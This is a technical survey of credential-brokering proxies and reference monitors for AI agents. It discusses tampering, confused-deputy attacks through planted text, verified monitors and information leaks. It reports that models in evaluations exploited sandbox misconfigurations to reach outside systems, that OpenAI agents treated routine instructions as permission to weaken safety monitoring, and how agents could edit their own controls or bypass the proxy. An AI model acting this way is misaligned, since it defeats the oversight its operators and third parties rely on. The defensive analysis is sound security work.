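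These figures count harmful incidents, not open connections, so they don't measure how often boundaries are misconfigured. An open connection was also unusually dangerous in these tests, because the models were attempting cyberattacks without the safeguards of Anthropic's released models. But the incidents show that specialists can believe for months that a sandbox is sealed when it isn't. Anthropic thinks that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. A proxy that only guarded Anthropic's own credentials would have done little to prevent them, because the models didn't need those credentials to reach other organizations' systems.

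Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic reviewed its internal evaluations and found other sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to a breach of an outside system. It now asks its testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep API keys outside the environment, and have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision. Anthropic has also added a classifier that stops a run if the model unexpectedly gets internet access.

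Hawk doesn't yet check its network settings automatically before a run, so METR tells operators to inspect them by hand before any sensitive test. Inspection can catch an obvious error in the rules, but it can't confirm that the network enforces them. A proxy can't confirm this either, because it has no record of traffic that bypasses it. The operator needs a test that tries to connect from inside the sandbox without going through the proxy, and should start the agent only if that attempt fails.

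## Whether the proxy can be protected from tampering and fully checked

Even if every request goes through the proxy, its checks are only as reliable as the program that makes them. Anderson also required that program to be tamper-proof and verifiable. Nobody can confirm the first property without the second, because a proxy too large to examine could contain a flaw that allows tampering.

### One store of secrets instead of many

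When each agent holds its own keys, an attacker who takes over one agent gets that agent's keys. If a proxy holds the keys instead, an attacker who takes over an agent gets none of them, but one who takes over the proxy can get the keys of every agent that uses it. Hartman lists eleven threats to the broker design and rates only the takeover of the proxy, TM-1, as critical.

Moving credentials from agents to a proxy is probably still worthwhile. Agents read text from strangers and run code that nobody has reviewed, whereas a proxy runs fixed code and isn't designed to follow instructions in the traffic it handles. An operator can also harden one program more easily than several hundred. But the proxy must interpret requests and responses that an attacker may have written, and a successful attack on it would do far more damage than the compromise of one agent.

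The risk also depends on how long the program holds a decrypted secret. Hartman's credential delivery point fetches the long-lived credential, uses it to mint a short-lived token and immediately wipes the credential from memory. An attacker inside the program could still copy the credential before it is wiped, and Hartman calls this risk irreducible for token minting. A proxy gateway needs the real credential for every request, so a busy one has some secret in memory almost all the time.

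### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests to many AI providers and holds its users' keys, much like a credential-brokering proxy. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered releases on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library from which developers install software. This was a supply-chain compromise, in which attackers corrupt software before it reaches its users instead of breaking into each user's system.

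According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the releases contained code that collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets from the machines that ran it and sent them out. The maintainers say the releases were available for about 40 minutes. A security firm quoted in The Record's *Supply chain attack hits widely-used AI package, risks impacting thousands of companies* said they were available for two hours or more, and that developers download the package three million times a day. The official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, was not affected because it installs preset versions of the software it depends on.

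Hartman's draft cites the LiteLLM compromise as its main motivation and reports that the attackers' campaign took over 300 GB of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. Both figures are for the whole campaign, so they don't measure the LiteLLM compromise itself. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), from the day before the draft's date, gives 300 GB as an estimate of everything the attackers had stolen, and the attackers had compromised several other projects that month.

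The 500,000 figure resembles one that the news site BleepingComputer got from unnamed sources and could not confirm. Its report, which Fixed Intel reposted, described about 500,000 separate data thefts, many of them duplicates. Data thefts are not corporate identities, so the draft's version has no clear support.

Later estimates are more careful but still don't show how many organizations were exposed through LiteLLM itself. In August, the security company CloudSEK linked the attack to more than 2,500 organizations and about 434,000 pipelines, the automated systems that test and package software. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports CloudSEK's warning that these figures describe possible exposure, not confirmed break-ins. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) then found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organizations it could examine,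 or 95%, had been exposed before the tampered releases went online. An earlier compromise of a different tool probably explains most of these earlier exposures.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally exposed a key in May and never revoked it. The tampered release was available for about two hours, and the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within hours someone was trying out stolen cloud credentials, although no organization had publicly confirmed a breach. Installing through Docker had protected users in March, but this time the malware also reached Docker images, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.

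The two incidents are as much a warning about brokers as an argument for them, although Hartman presents the March incident as exactly the problem that a broker solves. Malicious code in a tampered release could have stolen little of value from an agent's machine that held only placeholders, but in the broker itself it would have had access to every credential the broker held. Hartman's own description of TM-1 includes supply-chain attacks.

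### Defences and the risks they leave

Hartman's split between deciding on requests and delivering credentials protects the stored secrets if an attacker takes over the deciding part, but it helps less if the attacker takes over the delivery part. The delivery part should act only on signed approvals, but an attacker who controls it can ignore that rule and request any credentials that the vault's own access limits allow.

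In Hartman's version for a single computer, one program handles both delivery and access to the vault, and all the parts run on the same machine as the agents. Hartman calls the trust model identical to that of a large company's system. That seems too generous, since anyone who takes over the computer's operating system gains control of both functions.

The deciding part faces its own threat, TM-8, because it has to read values that the agent supplied, such as a channel or file name. If the software pastes those values into the text of a rule, a carefully written value could become part of the rule, much as planted text can become an instruction to a language model. Hartman therefore requires a typed, compiled policy language, in which the rules are fixed before any request arrives and each value the agent supplies can only be data of a declared kind, such as a number or a name. Hartman rates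 the remaining risk as low if the implementation is correct. However, a typed language does not prevent a well-formed rule from permitting too much.

A hardened runtime limits what an intruder can do after getting into the delivery part. Hartman wants the runtime to have no shell (a program for typing commands), restricted outgoing traffic and, where the hardware supports it, encrypted memory. Restricted traffic might well have blocked the LiteLLM thefts, because the malicious code sent the stolen data to an address unrelated to the gateway's work. But the restrictions have to let a proxy contact the services it brokers. Hartman reported that the same attackers could also send data out through a service that many companies' firewalls permit, and some proxies need that service too.

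Some processors can run a proxy in an enclave, an area of encrypted memory that even the computer's operating system can't read. This protects the proxy from its host only if the proxy checks all the data the host gives it. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) describes a sample program for Intel's enclaves that trusted a value from the untrusted host, which let the host forge a session.

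Under Hartman's rule, the broker fails closed, meaning that it stops issuing credentials when part of it fails. The rule has two partial exceptions. When the service that collects human approvals is down, low-risk requests continue. When the identity service is down, agents can keep using their existing identity documents, which last an hour by default. Otherwise, an outage stops new credentials for every agent at once.

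This creates the pressure that Hartman lists as threat TM-9. If the policy service fails shortly before a deadline, an engineer can get the agents working again by putting a key directly into their settings, and may then forget to remove it. The two-person emergency override gives staff a recorded alternative. However, software cannot stop an administrator who has the authority to replace it, and Hartman classes the remaining risk as a matter of governance and compliance.

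Exceptions can also accumulate without an emergency. When a rule blocks legitimate work, the quickest fix is to make it allow more, and nobody complains when a rule allows too much. Giving every exception an expiry date, as Hartman does with the emergency override, would at least force someone to review it.

### Agents with rights over their own controls

An agent may not need to break in, because it may already have permission to change the settings that govern it. In He and Yu's example, the agent had approval to open a firewall port for a new service. If the same firewall forces the agent's traffic through the proxy, an agent with broad enough rights could open a way around the proxy with an ordinary configuration change. Similarly, an agent that can edit the repository that holds the proxy's rules could change what the proxy allows.

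In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

In Anderson's access matrix, the proxy's rules, its code and the network settings are all objects, so leaving the agent's cells for them empty gives it no rights to change them directly. Finding the indirect routes is harder. For instance, an agent might be able to change the pipeline that builds the proxy, or two agents might each be able to edit the other's rules.

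LiteLLM's October compromise involved an indirect route of this kind. The key that the company failed to revoke belonged to an internal tool for running AI agents. According to Martin, the attacker used that tool to get a token with control over all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker was a person, as far as anyone has reported, but the tool already had a path to the gateway's source code. Silverlock's requirement that a human approve each policy change would help in such cases, provided no agent can use the approver's account.

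### What people have to trust

Anderson's requirement of smallness applies to everything that the proxy's security depends on. For a proxy that decrypts traffic, the list is long.

| Component | What a fault could allow |
|---|---|
| Traffic decryption | Someone on the network reads or alters requests and responses |
| Request parsing | The proxy approves one request, and the service reads the same text as a different one |
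| Policy, and the code that applies it | The proxy attaches a credential to a request that should not have one |
| Vault | Another program obtains the stored secrets |
| Certificates | An impostor poses as the service and collects the credential, or someone with the proxy's signing key poses as any website to the agent |
| Operating system | Another program reads the proxy's memory or changes its code |
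| Network rules | The agent reaches a service without going through the proxy |

The LiteLLM incidents show that the tools and accounts developers use to build and publish the proxy also need protection from tampering. Anderson wanted independent assurance about compilers for a similar reason. After the March incident, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images so that users can check where they came from. A signature confirms that whoever controls the signing key approved the file, but not that the file is harmless.

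Some of these components can be small, such as Chinaei's ARM, but ARM doesn't decrypt web traffic or hold the agent's credentials. A general-purpose operating system alone has millions of lines of code, many times the size of GCOS III, which Anderson already considered too large to analyse. A proxy on an ordinary server therefore fails the third requirement as strictly worded.

A proxy's designers can apply Anderson's idea of a small, provable kernel to the code that decides on requests, but they can't easily leave the parser out of that kernel, because a proxy that misreads a request could allow something its policy forbids. The proxy can reduce this risk by building a new request from the fields it has checked, instead of forwarding the agent's original text, so that the service receives only those fields.

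### Agenra's verified core

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) have proved parts of a monitor for agents correct. Their paper, *Agenra*, describes a policy language and the monitor, which checks an agent's tool calls. The monitor's core is written in Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a mathematical proof). The proofs cover the functions that run when an agent makes a call, rather than a separate model of them.

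Agenra deals with permissions that run out, like the limit of ten calls in Sweeney's example. Such permissions can behave strangely when someone revises them. Suppose an agent may delete A once and B once, and each call uses up the first permission on the list that fits:

1. The first permission covers one deletion of B, and the second covers one deletion of A. The agent can delete A and then B.
2. An administrator widens the first permission to cover either object.
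3. The agent deletes A, which now uses up the first permission. It can no longer delete B, because the second permission covers only A.
4. The agent can, however, delete A again.

The wider rule blocks legitimate work and also allows something the old rules forbade. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore treat two questions separately: whether the policy excludes every forbidden effect (safety), and whether every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works under the new one (preservation).

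To certify preservation, Agenra needs a simulation, which is a relation between the usage counters of the old and new policies. Whenever the old policy would accept a call and charge it to a permission, the new policy must be able to do the same in a way that keeps the counters related. If this holds for each single call, it holds for any finite sequence of calls. Raising a limit, adding a permission to the end of the list, and reordering permissions that don't affect each other always pass this test. For other changes to limited permissions, someone proposes a relation and Lean checks it.

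The proofs also cover failed calls, human approvals, resources the agent discovers during the task, and message contents that nobody listed in advance. A failed call still uses up its permission, so an agent can't get a second attempt by reporting an error.

Shivakumar and colleagues tested Agenra on 51 policy revisions they wrote. It certified all 21 that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that didn't, and replaying the calls confirmed every lost workflow. Agenra also certified a real change in which an open-source application raised its agent's quota. These are good results for the preservation check, though the researchers chose the revisions themselves.

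The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The monitor handles one call at a time. A proxy serving many requests at once would have to put those that share a limit into a queue.
- Outside services return the same results under the old policy and the new one.
- The Python code that translates policies and passes calls to Lean works correctly, as do Lean's compiler and runtime.
- Tools do only what their descriptions declare, and the application has classified its data sources correctly.
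- Every relevant action passes through the monitor, and nobody can modify the monitor.

The last assumption contains Anderson's other two requirements. Agenra's proofs show that the core decides correctly if something else prevents the agent from bypassing or tampering with it. The current version separates the agent from the monitor only by conventions within one Python program, and Shivakumar and colleagues state that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. An agent that writes and runs its own code would need to run in a sandbox, with the monitor outside it.

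### Comparing an agent with one that ignores planted instructions

In November 2026, Dongol, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, proposed a way to judge an agent without writing a full policy. The method compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model reads untrusted content only as data and never obeys instructions in it. The design has a security fault if an attacker can make the real agent do something that no attacker could make the reference agent do.

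Dongol defines three properties, including relative security and relative integrity. Relative security, which comes from earlier work, means that every leak from the real agent is also a possible leak from the reference. Relative integrity concerns actions. If two runs of the real agent have the same trusted inputs, such as the user's task, but differ in their effects or in the order of inputs and effects, the reference must be able to produce both sequences, though it may need different untrusted content to do so. Order matters because an attacker might delay a payment until after the user has cancelled it.

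Dongol's example is an agent told to pay the invoice in Bob's latest e-mail. If planted text tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory, the agent keeps its relative integrity, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice's payee field named Mallory. If the text makes the agent send Mallory a second payment of £1,000, or delete Bob's e-mail, the agent loses it, because no invoice could make the reference do either.

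Relative robustness, the strictest property, requires the same runs of the reference to reproduce both the leak and the effects. Otherwise an agent could pass the other two tests with different reference runs, even if the reference never leaks that secret and takes that action in the same run. Dongol's verdicts show why all three properties are useful:

| Agent | What an attacker can make it do | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
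|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that answers every e-mail with the user's calendar | Answer twice | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, as modelled on a published attack | Leak data through a normal part of its answer | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Support desk whose model checks customers' credentials | Accept any customer | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The support desk would pass the strictest test if no single input could get past the check for more than one valid credential. This condition is precise, but it covers a language model's behaviour on every possible input. Dongol replayed recorded attempts from a prompt-injection game and found at least one input that violated the condition, but this method can't rule out others.

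Dongol checked every definition, theorem and verdict in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. The theory of the two new properties takes 3,200 lines, and the agent examples and case studies take another 10,000. The proofs about agents cover models of the designs, not running products. They assume that the agent fixes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Many coding agents choose each step after seeing the result of the last one, so the verdicts don't directly apply to them. The model excludes side channels and the timing of effects.

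### Correct enforcement of a wrong policy

A proof of enforcement shows that the monitor allows only what the installed policy permits, but it takes the policy as given. To prove that the policy is right, someone would have to write down exactly what people want, and that description could be incomplete too.

Agenra's main example illustrates the difficulty. An agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. An early policy gave the agent one attempt to send a message, which could contain only public data and go only to Alice's address. The agent could still send Alice unrelated public text, so Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the message must come from the program that removes the private fields.

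The new rule still wasn't enough, because it checked only which program had produced the message. An attacker's document could go through the same program and on to Alice, using up the only permitted attempt so that the real report would never arrive. A further rule about where the program's input came from blocked this attack and still allowed all six legitimate ways of completing the task. Each version of the policy accurately stated at least part of what somebody intended, and the monitor could enforce each one correctly.

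Agenra certifies a revision if it preserves every workflow that worked before. It therefore certifies raising the number of permitted sends from one to two, even if the original task ruled out a second message. Agenra can search a finite model of the task for forbidden outcomes, but only for those that someone has described as forbidden.

Dongol's method also has this problem, because it treats a fault in the reference as normal. The assistant in the table sends the user's calendar to anyone who writes to it, yet it passes the relative security test because the reference does the same. An agent that paid both Bob and Mallory regardless of what the invoice contained would have relative integrity. Dongol regards that as a bug to fix in the plan.

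People have to test a credential-brokering proxy's policy separately from the program that enforces it. They can replay realistic tasks and check whether the right report reached the right person, which may reveal a missing rule. Until someone writes that rule, even a fully verified proxy will attach the credential to requests the rule would block.

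## Whether the proxy can tell whose authority a request should use

A proxy could use a credential on behalf of the wrong person even if it receives every request, resists tampering and applies its policy correctly. This is the confused deputy problem, which affected operating systems in Anderson's time and was named for a case involving a compiler.

### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a file in its own system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

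Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer gave the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply to a particular file. It should have used the customer's authority for the debugging output and the operators' authority for the statistics.

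The obvious fixes don't work well. Stopping the compiler from writing debugging output anywhere in the system directory would block people with legitimate access to that directory, while protecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Hardy points out that the code was correct when written and became wrong when the operators later added the permission. Tymshare's programmers then gave the compiler a command for choosing between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

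### The proxy as a deputy

The customer never obtained the compiler's permission, only the use of it. Hiding a credential from an agent therefore doesn't solve this problem.

Suppose a coding agent works through a proxy that holds an engineer's GitHub token. An outsider who can comment on issues but not delete branches posts a comment telling the agent to delete one. If the agent obeys, its request is well formed and goes to an approved host. A proxy that checks nothing else will add the token, and GitHub will treat the deletion as the engineer's own. Both the agent and the proxy have acted as confused deputies.

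| Hardy's story | With the agent as deputy | With the proxy as deputy |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Outsider who planted the text | Agent that sends the request |
| Compiler | Agent | Proxy |
| Operators who gave the compiler its permission | User who gave the agent its access | User who stored a token in the proxy |
| Customer's own authority | Outsider's right to comment | Permissions in the agent's row of the access matrix |
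| File name from the customer | Branch name in the planted comment | Branch name in the request |
| Billing file | The branch | The branch |

The proxy can fix its own part of the problem by applying the agent's row of the matrix, so that it refuses the deletion no matter who suggested it. But the agent is allowed to write to its own branch, and planted text could cause it to write something harmful there. The proxy could catch that only if the request showed whether it came from the engineer's task or the outsider's comment, which an ordinary web request doesn't.

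### One proxy for many programs

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* includes rules for a related case, in which one proxy connects many programs to an outside service. Such a proxy may register with the service once and use the same identity for every program. When a user approves access, the service may remember the approval and not ask again. A malicious program that connects through the proxy could then benefit from an approval the user gave for a different program.

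*Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification, therefore requires these proxies to get the user's consent separately for each program that registers itself. The proxy must keep its own record of approved programs and check that record before contacting the service. The specification also discourages the self-registration feature behind the problem, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

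The specification also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a token from one of its clients to another service. A server may accept only tokens issued for it, and must use a separate token for any service it calls. Otherwise clients could bypass the server's checks, and the other service might treat an unvalidated token as validated.

A credential-brokering proxy fits this rule well because the agent's token works only at the proxy, which swaps it for a different credential. But the swap removes the agent's identity from the request, so only the proxy can enforce limits narrower than the credential's own.

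Servers don't always follow these rules. The previous specification, from the Model Context Protocol (2025), made authorization optional. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without any authentication. The survey's researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

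### Narrower permissions, named users and human approval

Narrower permissions are the simplest fix. If the operators had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have sent debugging output to the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection. Similarly, a token limited to one repository still leaves that repository exposed to planted text.

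The Model Context Protocol's draft *Security Best Practices* recommend starting with low-risk permissions, such as reading, and requesting others when the agent first needs them. They warn servers against treating the permissions in a token as sufficient without making their own authorization decisions. But they make a large exception when a server doesn't specify which permissions it needs. The client then requests every permission the server lists, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones matter, and the user or the token's issuer has to shorten the list.

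Another fix is a token that records on whose behalf the agent acts. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, can name the user and each agent in a chain. A service can then refuse anything the user couldn't do personally, which helps when someone with few rights uses a powerful shared agent. It doesn't help with planted text. In the branch example, the token would correctly name the engineer, who started the agent and may delete branches, but not the outsider. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, argues similarly that OAuth can determine whether a user may use a server but not whether a particular operation, prompted by a particular piece of text, should reach a particular resource.

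Human approval helps because the approver may know what the task was meant to achieve. If the request names the branch, the engineer will probably recognise an unwanted deletion. A plausible but wrong e-mail address is harder to spot, especially for someone who approves many requests.

The approval also has to cover exactly what the agent will send. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) ties each approval to one action with its exact arguments in one session, and the agent can use each approval only once. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless call and use it for a harmful one.

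### Capabilities

Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which both name a resource and grant the authority to use it. The operators would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. The compiler would write to each file with the capability it had received for that file. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it, because a file name alone would not grant access.

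Hardy reports that capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems built on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. That would help with Anderson's third requirement. But Hardy thought that systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. A proxy in front of existing web services also combines the two.

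Semgrep proposes capabilities for Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. An agent asked to summarize quarterly reports would request a capability to read one folder for a few minutes. The server would grant only what the request, the available permissions and the policy all allowed, and would reject any call without a suitable capability. If the agent followed an instruction in a report to delete files, the deletion would fail.

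This works if the agent requests its capabilities before it reads anything untrusted. An agent that has already read planted text might request the wrong ones, so the policy would still have to specify which requests to refuse. The protection would also be incomplete at first, because in the first two of Semgrep's three stages of adoption, calls without a capability would still use the agent's broader authority.

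### What the 2016 proofs show

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is free from these attacks. They used a small programming language in which each part of a program runs with a fixed level of authority and each memory location has an owner. An attacker can insert any code into one low-authority part. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if, for every location the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

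- The final value is the same whatever code the attacker inserts.
- The attacker could have written that final value directly, without the deputy's help.

If neither holds, the attacker has used the deputy to do something the attacker's own authority didn't allow. The definition exempts parts of the program the designer has deliberately opened to outside influence. For example, the size of a customer's source file may properly affect the customer's bill.

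Rajani and colleagues compared ordinary access control, which checks each attempt to write, with capabilities. In their version of capabilities, a part of the program can't obtain a reference to a location it has no authority to write to. They proved that both methods stop a program from writing beyond its own authority, but access control gives no protection against a confused deputy.

Capabilities stop the attack on Hardy's compiler, in which the attacker names the target, but not attacks that influence how the deputy uses a capability it already has. In one example, the deputy copies a value from a location the attacker controls into a protected one. In another, the attacker sets a true-or-false value that determines which of two numbers the deputy writes.

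They then proved that capabilities prevent every confused deputy attack if, at the start, neither the trusted parts of the program nor the memory contains references to the protected locations. A deputy that never holds any authority the attacker lacks is safe, but it has little use. Rajani and colleagues consider the proof's conditions so strict that they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

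Tracking provenance, meaning where each value came from, gave better results. The system labels every value according to the least trusted source that affected it, and refuses to write a value with the attacker's label to a protected location. A simpler version follows only values that the program reads or copies. Full tracking also covers decisions, such as the choice between two numbers.

| Method | Attacker names the target | Attacker supplies the value | Attacker influences a decision |
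|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Capabilities | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Simple provenance tracking | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Full provenance tracking | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Full tracking prevents all confused deputy attacks in the language studied without the strict conditions, but it refuses some harmless programs and takes more work at run time.

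Planted text mostly works in ways that capabilities don't prevent. The agent already has permission to write to its branch, and the outsider who planted the text influences what it writes or which permitted action it chooses. Replacing broad tokens with capabilities would still help, because the outsider could then direct the agent only to resources for which the agent holds a capability.

Full provenance tracking would be hard to apply to a language model, because anything the model has read may affect everything it produces later. After the agent opened one untrusted page, a strict system would have to label all its later actions as the attacker's. Designers who want the agent to remain useful usually track something narrower, such as where a recipient's address came from.

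### IntentFlow

Even a value from a trusted source can be wrong. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a quarterly summary to "my manager". A check on the address's origin will block the message if the agent copied the address from a planted web page. But the check will let the message through if the agent picked the legal team's address from the company directory, a trusted source, even though the user authorized only the manager's address.

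Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, built IntentFlow to catch both errors. It runs between the agent's model and its tools and checks each argument of a call, such as an e-mail's recipient or subject. The procedure is as follows:

1. A language model turns the user's request into an "intent contract", a list of what the user authorized, such as an action, a recipient and a file path. A directory translates phrases like "my manager" into addresses.
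2. When the agent proposes a call, IntentFlow traces each argument to its source.
3. It identifies the arguments that determine whom or what the call reaches. Each of these must match the contract or appear in the user's request, and must come from a permitted source.
4. Arguments that only supply content, such as the text of a message, may also come from documents.
5. IntentFlow blocks the call, allows it, changes part of its content or asks the user to confirm it. Just before an approved call runs, IntentFlow checks that nothing in it has changed.

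The researchers wrote 50 attacks in which the wrong value came from trusted company material. They compared IntentFlow with a check that looked only at where a value came from, and with a simplified check they modelled on CaMeL, a defence that controls how data moves between an agent's tools.

| Check | Attacks that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Origin only | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
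| CaMeL-style | 0 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| IntentFlow | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The CaMeL-style check accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the user's request, so it refused tasks in which the user referred to a person or database by another name. Ameur and colleagues didn't run the real CaMeL, and they warn against using this result to rank it.

Of a broader set of 200 attacks, 101 got past the origin check and 24 got past IntentFlow. All 24 changed content, such as an e-mail's subject or the text of a file. None of the 134 attacks on arguments that determine a call's target succeeded against IntentFlow. An attacker could still put a phishing message in an e-mail to the right person, a risk that the researchers leave out of scope.

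Another test used a live model, GPT-4o-mini. In 110 attacked tasks the model proposed 17 corrupted calls, and IntentFlow blocked all of them. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the blocking rate extends down to 81.6%. In 16 of the 17 calls, the attacker had put the instruction in one document and the false value in another. The agent also completed 48 of 50 harmless tasks, all of which involved e-mail.

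The results also depend on information that IntentFlow might not have in normal use. In both the main tests and the live test, the researchers supplied correct intent contracts and identified any documents in which attackers had planted text. They also specified in advance which arguments determine a call's target. When they had software infer this for 150 arguments from other companies' tools, it missed 25.9% of the arguments that needed the strict check. Replacing the supplied contracts with model-written ones for 400 tasks changed no decisions, but the researchers concede that those tasks weren't a hard test of how well the model reads requests.

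Ambiguous requests are another difficulty. In a test of calls to database and web addresses, the strict version of IntentFlow completed only 14 of 30 harmless tasks. A version that asked the user about unclear cases completed 28 and let no attacks through, but that result assumes the user always answers correctly.

IntentFlow comes closest to determining whose authority a request should use, because it compares the request with what the user asked for. A network proxy could make the same comparison only if the harness sent it the intent contract, and the agent must not be able to alter the contract in transit.

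### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent may divide a task among sub-agents, which may delegate parts of it in turn. A proxy at the end of this chain receives a request from a program the user has never dealt with. A token can list every party in the chain, but as Muruaga explains, the list doesn't make each agent's authority narrower than the previous one's.

In Muruaga's design, each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the actions it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When one agent delegates to another, software outside both agents combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

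S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both the main agent's scope and the scope of its own role, and it must obey any prohibition in either. For example, if the main agent may read and comment in repositories 1 and 2, and the sub-agent's role allows reading and deleting in repositories 2 and 3, the sub-agent may only read repository 2. Agents also inherit limits on the total damage they could do, minus what earlier agents have already used. Muruaga proves that what an agent can reach never grows as authority passes down the chain.

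Muruaga's system keeps a list of forbidden combinations of actions. It remembers earlier actions and refuses any new one that would complete a combination on the list. Like Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, this can stop an agent that has read confidential files from sending them out. Muruaga proves that the system prevents every prohibited outcome that requires such a combination, provided the list covers all of these combinations and the system handles one request at a time.

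Muruaga's tests show that the system depends heavily on that list. On InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because the action was within the agent's scope and the system doesn't check arguments. IntentFlow checks arguments but keeps no record of earlier calls, so the two designs would complement each other.

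Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, Muruaga's restrictions also lowered the rate at which agents completed legitimate tasks, by 13.9 percentage points under the strict rules and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve actions. An attacker could also avoid the forbidden combinations by splitting the actions across two sessions, because the system remembers actions only within a single session.

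Dantuluri and Sundi examined whether common software for building agents limits delegation. They tested LangGraph, read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's specification. With default settings, none of the four prevented confused deputy attacks. The first three had no built-in limits on delegated authority, although none is presented as an authorization system. MCP had some limits, such as tokens that work at only one server, but it didn't require each agent in a chain to have less authority than the one before.

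The researchers also built a broker that issues a new token at each step. The token covers only the sub-agent's part of the task, expires soon and works only for that sub-agent. In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker who controlled a sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions. When the agents shared one broad token, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions in the environment. The comparison illustrates the value of narrow delegation, but the size of the difference depends mainly on the sizes the researchers chose for the tasks and the environment.

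Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product called LLM Shield that they say follows the same principles. They haven't released the broker's code, and their tests didn't use a live model. Their claim that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks is too broad. The broker blocks misuse that goes beyond the sub-agent's part of the task, but if that part includes deleting a branch, planted text could still lead the sub-agent to delete it at the wrong time.

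To catch such a misuse, the proxy would need the user's original request as well as the chain of permissions. Muruaga's system carries a signed task description that the agents can't change, but the description specifies only types of action and groups of resources. A proxy at the end of the chain could check a sub-agent's request against what the user wanted only if the description included specific values, such as the name of the branch and the conditions for deleting it.

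## What can leak through permitted requests

A request can use the right person's authority on the right resource and still leak information. Suppose a user lets an agent read medical records and book appointments. If the agent books a patient into a cancer clinic, anyone who can see the booking can guess the diagnosis, even though the agent had permission both to read the record and to make the booking. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, described the general problem a year after Anderson's report.

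### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can stop the service from reading other files, but the service might still pass the data it receives to the service's owner. The customer can see wrong results if the service does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can't transmit information to anyone except the customer. In the case of AI agents, the agent is the service, the user is the customer, and anyone who shouldn't see the data takes the owner's place.

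Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels use anything that the service can write and another program can read, such as a file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill, because the owner gets a copy.
- Covert channels use things not meant to carry information at all, such as the service's effect on how busy the computer is.

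Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.

The simplest way to prevent leaks is total isolation, in which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical because even routine calls to the supervisor can leak information. An agent in a sandbox with no network is almost totally isolated, but it can't use any outside service.

Transitivity is a looser rule that lets a confined program call a program the customer doesn't trust, but only if that program is also confined. The supervisor can't be confined, so the customer has to trust it. This rule is hard to follow with agents because an operator can't confine GitHub or a payment processor. The operator must either trust the service with whatever the agent might send or not connect the agent to it.

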